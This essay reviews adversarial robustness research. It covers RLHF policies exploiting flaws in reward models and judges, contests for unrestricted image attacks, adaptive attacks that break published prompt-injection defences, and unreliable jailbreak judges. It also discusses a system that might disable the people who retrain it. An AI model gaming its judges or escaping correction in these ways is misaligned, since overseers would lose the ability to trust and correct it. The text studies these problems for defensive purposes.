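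FAR.AI put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society at 20%, and the chance of never solving it at 35%. It was therefore most enthusiastic about alignment methods that would still work even if the helper models they rely on can be fooled.

### What kind of attacker is an optimizer?

RLHF can be compared with an attack using the elements of a threat model. Training rewards the policy for a high score, whether the score comes from real quality or from the reward model's error, while a deliberate attacker wants only the error. The usual form of reinforcement learning resembles a black-box attack because it uses the reward model's scores but not its gradient. It makes up for this with many attempts. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers each gets 76,800 scores, while the black-box image attack of Chen and colleagues used at most 720 queries per picture. The policy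 may produce any text, but it can learn only from the answers it tries. The reward model's developers move first, so the policy trains against a finished model unless they retrain it during the run.

Overoptimizing a reward model without aiming to fool it is a weak attack, measured by how often the model ranks a worse answer above a better one. Bukharin and colleagues compared their adversary with a policy trained on the reward model for three times as long as was useful. When a gold model judged the answers, the adversary succeeded on every prompt and the overtrained policy on 7.6%. When people judged the answers, the overtrained policy succeeded 18% to 24% of the time against the three leading reward models. Its answers were often still good, with minor faults such as too much formatting.

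An optimizer also finds different weaknesses from those an attacker would choose. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw in a model judge a policy would exploit first by multiplying how often the policy already produces a kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. If the judge accepts one kind 90% of the time but the policy produces it only once in 1,000 answers, that kind earns about 0.23 rewards per training step of 256 answers. A second kind that the judge accepts only 30% of the time, but that makes up 2% of the policy's answers, earns about 1.5 rewards per step. An attacker would choose the first flaw, but training reinforces the second one first.

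In all 12 of their main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the first flaw it exploited had the highest product. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. The policy exploited flaws only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem. If the policy rarely solves the problem, a bad answer that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded, which gives it a large effect. On easy problems, several correct answers usually earn the same reward, so the bad answer gains little by comparison. A policy seems more likely to learn a judge's errors when real improvement is hard to find.

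Only 19 of about 175,000 answers from the original policy contained these flaws, so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training data. Without this, no policy exploited a flaw within 300 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies found their strategy without such help, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. Longer training may also make an optimizer more like an attacker. In four runs, the policy first exploited a flaw that the judge accepted less often. By the end of three of them, it had mostly switched to one that the judge accepted more often.

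Optimization can exploit a judge's mistakes without any intention to deceive. Liu and colleagues' policy produced persuasive, misleading answers because such answers had earned high scores. In Christiano's terms, the judge's mistake is a benign failure, but training makes the policy exploit it consistently. A policy that understood its situation and manipulated the judge for its own reasons would be a malign failure, and probably a much more effective attacker.

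### A budget on the policy

Many developers limit overoptimization by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This works somewhat like a perturbation budget, since it keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is more reliable. But it limits the policy as a whole instead of each output. If the original policy gives a certain answer once in a million times and the new one gives it 1% of the time, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, far less than for choosing the best of ten answers. If the reward model overrates that answer by 1,000 points, the average score rises by about 10.

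*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large ones are not very rare, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the original policy and no gain in real quality. If errors and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise quality without limit.

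Kwa and colleagues then tested two reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring sequences, but the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of over 13 for a gain of less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues think that errors and quality are probably not independent in practice, and that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

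A budget also has to be the right size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further optimization, and the policy risks exploiting errors instead. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted this formula closely. The formula implies that collecting 300,000 comparisons instead of 3,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about a quarter.

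In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Unlike a perturbation budget for images, which is supposed to guarantee that the original label still applies, a KL budget offers no such guarantee for any single answer, so it makes overoptimization less likely without ruling it out.

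### Training on the odd outputs

In the discussion of Christiano's research agenda, Yudkowsky worried that powerful optimization would produce strange inputs on which learned models fail. Christiano agreed that a model trained only on normal inputs would probably do badly on them, but replied that developers can keep training the model on the strange inputs their system produces as those inputs change. He expected the total number of errors to grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so the error rate would keep falling.

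Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose developers divide a run that covers a total distance d into k equal parts and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$k \times \frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

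Each doubling of the number of retraining rounds adds the same amount to the reward, βd log 2. Retraining therefore reduces the errors behind β but not the regressional errors in α. The formula has to fail at some point, because it implies that reward grows without limit as rounds are added.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a gold reward model. Overoptimization decreased, especially when each new reward model was trained on the comparisons from all earlier rounds. But for most methods the improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Policies that started from an overoptimized predecessor often failed to recover, so restarting from the original policy each round was safer. These results and the success of Bukharin and colleagues' two rounds of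 retraining support Christiano's reply for ordinary errors.

Retraining works only if somebody recognizes the bad outputs. FAR.AI warns that a system may exploit its overseer faster than people can supply corrections, or may learn to fool people too. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, fresh labels from the gold judge would have made matters worse, because that judge approved the misleading answers. People who read the answers could have corrected the judge, but this will get harder as the work becomes too difficult for people to evaluate.

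Christiano makes an exception for failures that nobody can undo. Suppose a system's errors grow with the square root of the number of its decisions, so that it makes 1,000 errors in its first million decisions and 10,000 in its first 100 million. The error rate has fallen from 0.1% to 0.01%, which would be excellent progress for a system that writes advertisements. But the system has made 9,000 more errors, and if one of them disables the people or programs that retrain it, it can't be retrained again.

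## Can robustness to unrestricted inputs be tested?

A single clear picture of a bird that a classifier confidently labels "bicycle" refutes the claim that it never makes confident mistakes. No number of failed attacks can establish the claim, because a better attacker might still succeed. A failed attack is still evidence, and its strength depends on how good the attackers are at breaking defences that can be broken. Let p be the probability beforehand that a defence is robust, and q the probability that the attackers would find a failure if it is not. If they find none, then

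$$P(\text{robust} \mid \text{no failure found}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

Suppose one defence in ten is robust. If a defence survives attackers who can break 95% of non-robust defences, the probability that it is robust rises from 10% to 69%. If the attackers can break only 30% of non-robust defences, the probability rises to 14%. For attacks within a perturbation budget, researchers have standard tools such as AutoAttack and years of experience with what those tools miss, which helps them estimate the percentage attackers can break. When any input is allowed, that estimate is mostly guesswork. Researchers have tried to raise the percentage by holding contests, offering prizes and building attacks that adapt to each defence.

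### A prize for surviving 90 days

In 2018, Brown and colleagues proposed the bird-or-bicycle contest, in which models may abstain when unsure. Attackers get the trained model and all its code, so they can search for failures on their own computers for as long as they like. They may use photographs, 3D renders, edited composites, pictures from a generative model or anything else that shows a bird or a bicycle (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*).

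At least three judges must all be certain of the answer. The bird or bicycle has to be complete, unobstructed and large in the frame, and paintings and toys don't count. These rules make the task as easy as possible for the defender, but they exclude much of A_u, such as images of a bicycle half hidden behind a tree.

In the contest, the organizers or the defenders offer a small bounty for the first valid picture that fools a particular model. The first model to survive for 90 days wins half of the total prize money. The organizers publish all attacks every week, and each new model must withstand all earlier attacks. Before the main prize is paid, a review board checks every picture the judges rejected, in case one was a valid attack. Each team may submit only ten pictures a day, but this hardly limits attackers who have already found pictures that fool their own copy of the model.

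An unclaimed bounty suggests that no skilled attacker who knew about it thought the reward was worth the work of finding a failure. It is therefore weak evidence of robustness if the reward is small or few people try to claim it.

### A perfect score on the warm-up

The organizers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One rotated and shifted pictures, and the other two made small pixel changes, measured in L∞ and L2. Each model's score is its accuracy when it answers on 80% of the pictures.

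| Model | Date | Rotations and shifts | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two ResNets were the organizers' own baselines. Zhang and Li's entry took its name from TRADES, a form of adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a version of TRADES for this task that also resists rotations and shifts. When the researchers attacked the resulting model, the altered pictures of bicycles had obvious features of birds, and the altered pictures of birds had features of bicycles. This is encouraging because judges would probably reject many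 such pictures as ambiguous, so an attacker would have to find another kind of failure.

Brown and colleagues also showed that a good score against fixed attacks can be weak evidence of robustness. They wrote a defence a few lines long that adds slight random noise to each picture, runs an ordinary model, and rounds its output so that the winning label gets 1 and the other gets 0. This completely stops both pixel attacks. The L∞ attack makes tiny changes and uses the model's change in confidence to choose its next step. A fall from 70% to 69% would normally show which direction to take, but after rounding the output is 1 both times. The L2 attack moves along the boundary between the two labels, which the noise keeps shifting.

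The rounding and noise don't make the model any better at recognizing birds. An attacker who read the code could ignore the rounding and average over the noise. Neither helps against the rotation and shift attack, because that attack tries every combination on a grid and needs no feedback.

A perfect score in the warm-up cannot rule out such tricks, though nothing suggests that Qin and Uesato's entry relied on them, and Uesato had helped devise the L∞ attack that the entry withstood. The warm-up also used only 100 pictures for the L2 attack. Even if those had been a random sample of possible attacks, 100 correct answers would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3%, whereas the contest allows no failures.

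The full contest seems never to have taken place, so the attackers it was designed for never tested Qin and Uesato's model. The organizers announced that they were verifying Qin and Uesato's result and preparing to launch, and that notice was still up in November 2025. The contest code that Brown and colleagues published has not changed since September 2020.

### A contest for attackers

A contest held in 2021 tested attacks instead of defences. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao et al., 2021) describes how teams altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers they could not inspect. A program scored the first two rounds by multiplying three numbers: the share of pictures that fooled the classifiers, a measure of how natural the pictures looked, and a measure of how close they were to the originals.

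People scored the final round, which used 5,000 new photographs. For each altered picture that fooled the classifier, five people voted on whether it still showed the same thing as the original, and five graded its quality. If the majority thought the meaning had changed, the picture earned nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, depending on its average grade out of five. (The written instructions make 1 the best grade, but the formula rewards high grades, so one of them must be the wrong way round.)

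The winning team scored 2,210 points out of a possible 5,000, and the runner-up scored 2,114. Appearance strongly affected the ranking. Judging from the published scores, the winners fooled the classifier on about 78% of the photographs, with an average appearance grade of 2.85. The fourth-place team fooled it on 95% but averaged only 1.9.

*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) describes the winning method. The winners used one group of networks to alter each photograph and a second group to stand in for the classifier they could not see. They started with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and raised it in steps until the second group's confidence in the correct label fell below 1% or the budget reached 64/255. A norm-bounded attack with an adjustable budget therefore won a contest for unrestricted attacks. The teams in fourth and fifth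 place also used norm-bounded attacks, with fixed L∞ budgets of 32/255 and 16/255 respectively. The fourth-placed team had tried several other approaches and chose this one because it scored better.

Chen and colleagues rewarded closeness to the original partly to stop teams from submitting public pictures that classifiers are known to get wrong, which they considered meaningless for the competition. Submitting such pictures is the guess-and-check attack that Gilmer and colleagues described, and a real attacker would have no reason to avoid it. With this scoring, the contest mainly measured how well teams could make inconspicuous changes that fool an unfamiliar classifier.

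It is also unclear how many teams took part. Chen and colleagues report 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams, while Liu and colleagues say they came first out of 1,559. Neither explains the difference, but the larger number may include teams that registered and never submitted. Teams could refine their methods over several rounds, so an average of about 30 submissions per team seems more plausible than fewer than two. The lower figure of 100 is therefore a safer estimate of how many teams made a real attempt.

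### Does an adversarial image have to look untouched?

Under *SCOOTER*'s definition, an unrestricted adversarial example must look unmodified and cannot be an image generated from scratch. Song and colleagues' generated digits would therefore not qualify, even if an image clearly showed a 3.

In a study of six attacks, each participant rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 pictures altered by one of the attacks, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Participants gave 34,600 ratings in total. Three of the attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) were diffusion-based. All six targeted an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier.

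| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered | Average rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| Bhattad and colleagues, colour | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| *Natural Color Fool* | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

An attack could pass only if its pictures' average rating was within 0.2 of the average for the unaltered photographs. The smallest gap was 1.1, for AdvPP, and the largest was 2.7, for *Natural Color Fool*. The test requires positive evidence that the two averages are close. If it only looked for a significant difference, an attack could pass because the study was too small to detect one, much as a defence can pass because its attackers were too weak.

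The attack that fooled the classifier most often was also the easiest for people to spot. Automated measures of image quality did not reflect this, and a combined ranking of eight of them put *Natural Color Fool* first. One of the eight is closely related to the naturalness score in the 2021 contest. The language model GPT-4o was a better substitute for human judges. It recognized around nine in ten altered pictures from four of the attacks, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's.

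These results refute the claim that such attacks are invisible, but visible attacks can still be valid. If an attack colours a lizard bright red, the image is obviously altered but still clearly shows a lizard. A classifier that labels it as something else has made the kind of blatant error that Brown and colleagues wanted to eliminate. In their contest, an altered picture of a bird would count if every judge was certain it showed a real bird.

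The right standard depends on the attacker. Someone trying to get past both a camera and a guard needs to look genuine, but a spammer or a phone thief does not. Even where appearances matter, *SCOOTER* sets a higher standard than most attackers need to meet. Its participants had just read about common kinds of modification and practised spotting them, and they were not very sure about the unaltered photographs either. A busy content moderator would probably miss some of the changes they noticed.

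For an unrestricted threat model, requiring that a picture's correct label stay clear is a better standard than requiring that the picture look untouched. The stricter requirement discards valid failures and makes the model seem safer. Under it, none of the six attacks in this study broke the classifier. If a clear label is enough, *Natural Color Fool* may have broken it on up to 92% of the photographs, depending on how many still clearly showed the original object.

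### Attackers who know the defence

Many language model developers repeat the problem of the bird-or-bicycle warm-up by testing their defences on a fixed set of published attack prompts, or by running a standard attack program without adjusting it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

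They used four kinds of attack. Each repeatedly tries an input, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The first follows gradients, which is still unreliable for text. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The third keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model suggest variations on the best ones. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 participants.

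The defences included extra instructions to the model, training on known attacks, separate filters, and hidden checks for signs of tampering. Two defences that add instructions had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of prompt injections, but they let through more than 95% of the attacks found by the search. For a model trained to resist prompt injections, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2% to 96%. One filter did somewhat better, letting through 71%.

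MELON is a defence that runs the model a second time to check for hidden instructions. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with a full description.

These figures show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort a real attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allowed a large amount of computing, and against the filters their search had access to a confidence score that a real attacker might not get. In Gilmer and colleagues' view of security, a defence that makes attacks much harder may still be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, but argue that developers should not call such a defence robust.

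On a selected subset of defences and tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them. If we take 69% as q in the formula above, a failed search would raise the probability that a defence is robust only from 10% to 26%. This is a rough estimate, because the 69% is a share of test cases rather than of defences. The contest may also have involved more effort than the automated search, since hundreds of people took part.

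The comparison dates from October 2025. The language models that write the attacks have improved a great deal since then, so automated attackers may have caught up with people. Better automated attackers would let developers run a strong attack on every new version of a defence without organizing a contest each time. Outside researchers would still struggle to compare results over time because, as Rando and colleagues point out, companies often update their models without announcing it and quickly patch them against specific attacks that people report.

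### Who decides whether an attack worked?

An automated attacker may produce thousands of outputs, far more than people can read, so researchers usually have another model judge which ones are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges with people on outputs from attacks on four language models. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged as harmful and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, even though they counted any answer that tried to comply, whether or not its instructions would work.

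Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample of these outputs. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only outputs the first judge had flagged, which excluded most plain refusals. The judges would probably do better on an ordinary mixture, but the flagged outputs are the ones researchers report as successful attacks.

The judge's errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One such attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers, so each attempt adds another chance of a false positive. Against one model, this attack had the highest reported success rate of those compared, but the lowest after correcting for the judge's errors.

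The correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. With a share of 22%, a reported success rate of 90% becomes about 20%. The corrected rate is reasonable if each request yields one flagged output, but too low if it yields several. If each flagged output has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first.

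Some attacks use the judge's score to decide what to try next, so they can overoptimize against the judge just as they could against a reward model. In one study, people did not consistently find the outputs more harmful as the attacks progressed.

Judges can also miss successful attacks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges on 596 human-labelled answers. A classifier specialized for this task caught about 97% of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65%. The same defence could therefore look about ten times as safe with one of these judges as with another. With access to the specialized classifier's parameters, the researchers also reversed its verdict on 21 of 30 answers that it had confidently identified as harmful.

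*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of answers raised the share of harmful answers that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A defence that only changes how a model writes could therefore make the model appear safer. Rando and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a defence uses the tester's judge as its own filter. The filter blocks everything the judge would flag, so the defence gets a perfect score however many harmful answers the judge misses.

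Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure the attacks had not just fooled the judge that scored them. Checking successes by hand is practical because a few confirmed ones are enough to refute a claim of robustness. A developer who reports that no attack succeeded has no such short list, and has to rely on the judge's label for every output it marked as harmless.
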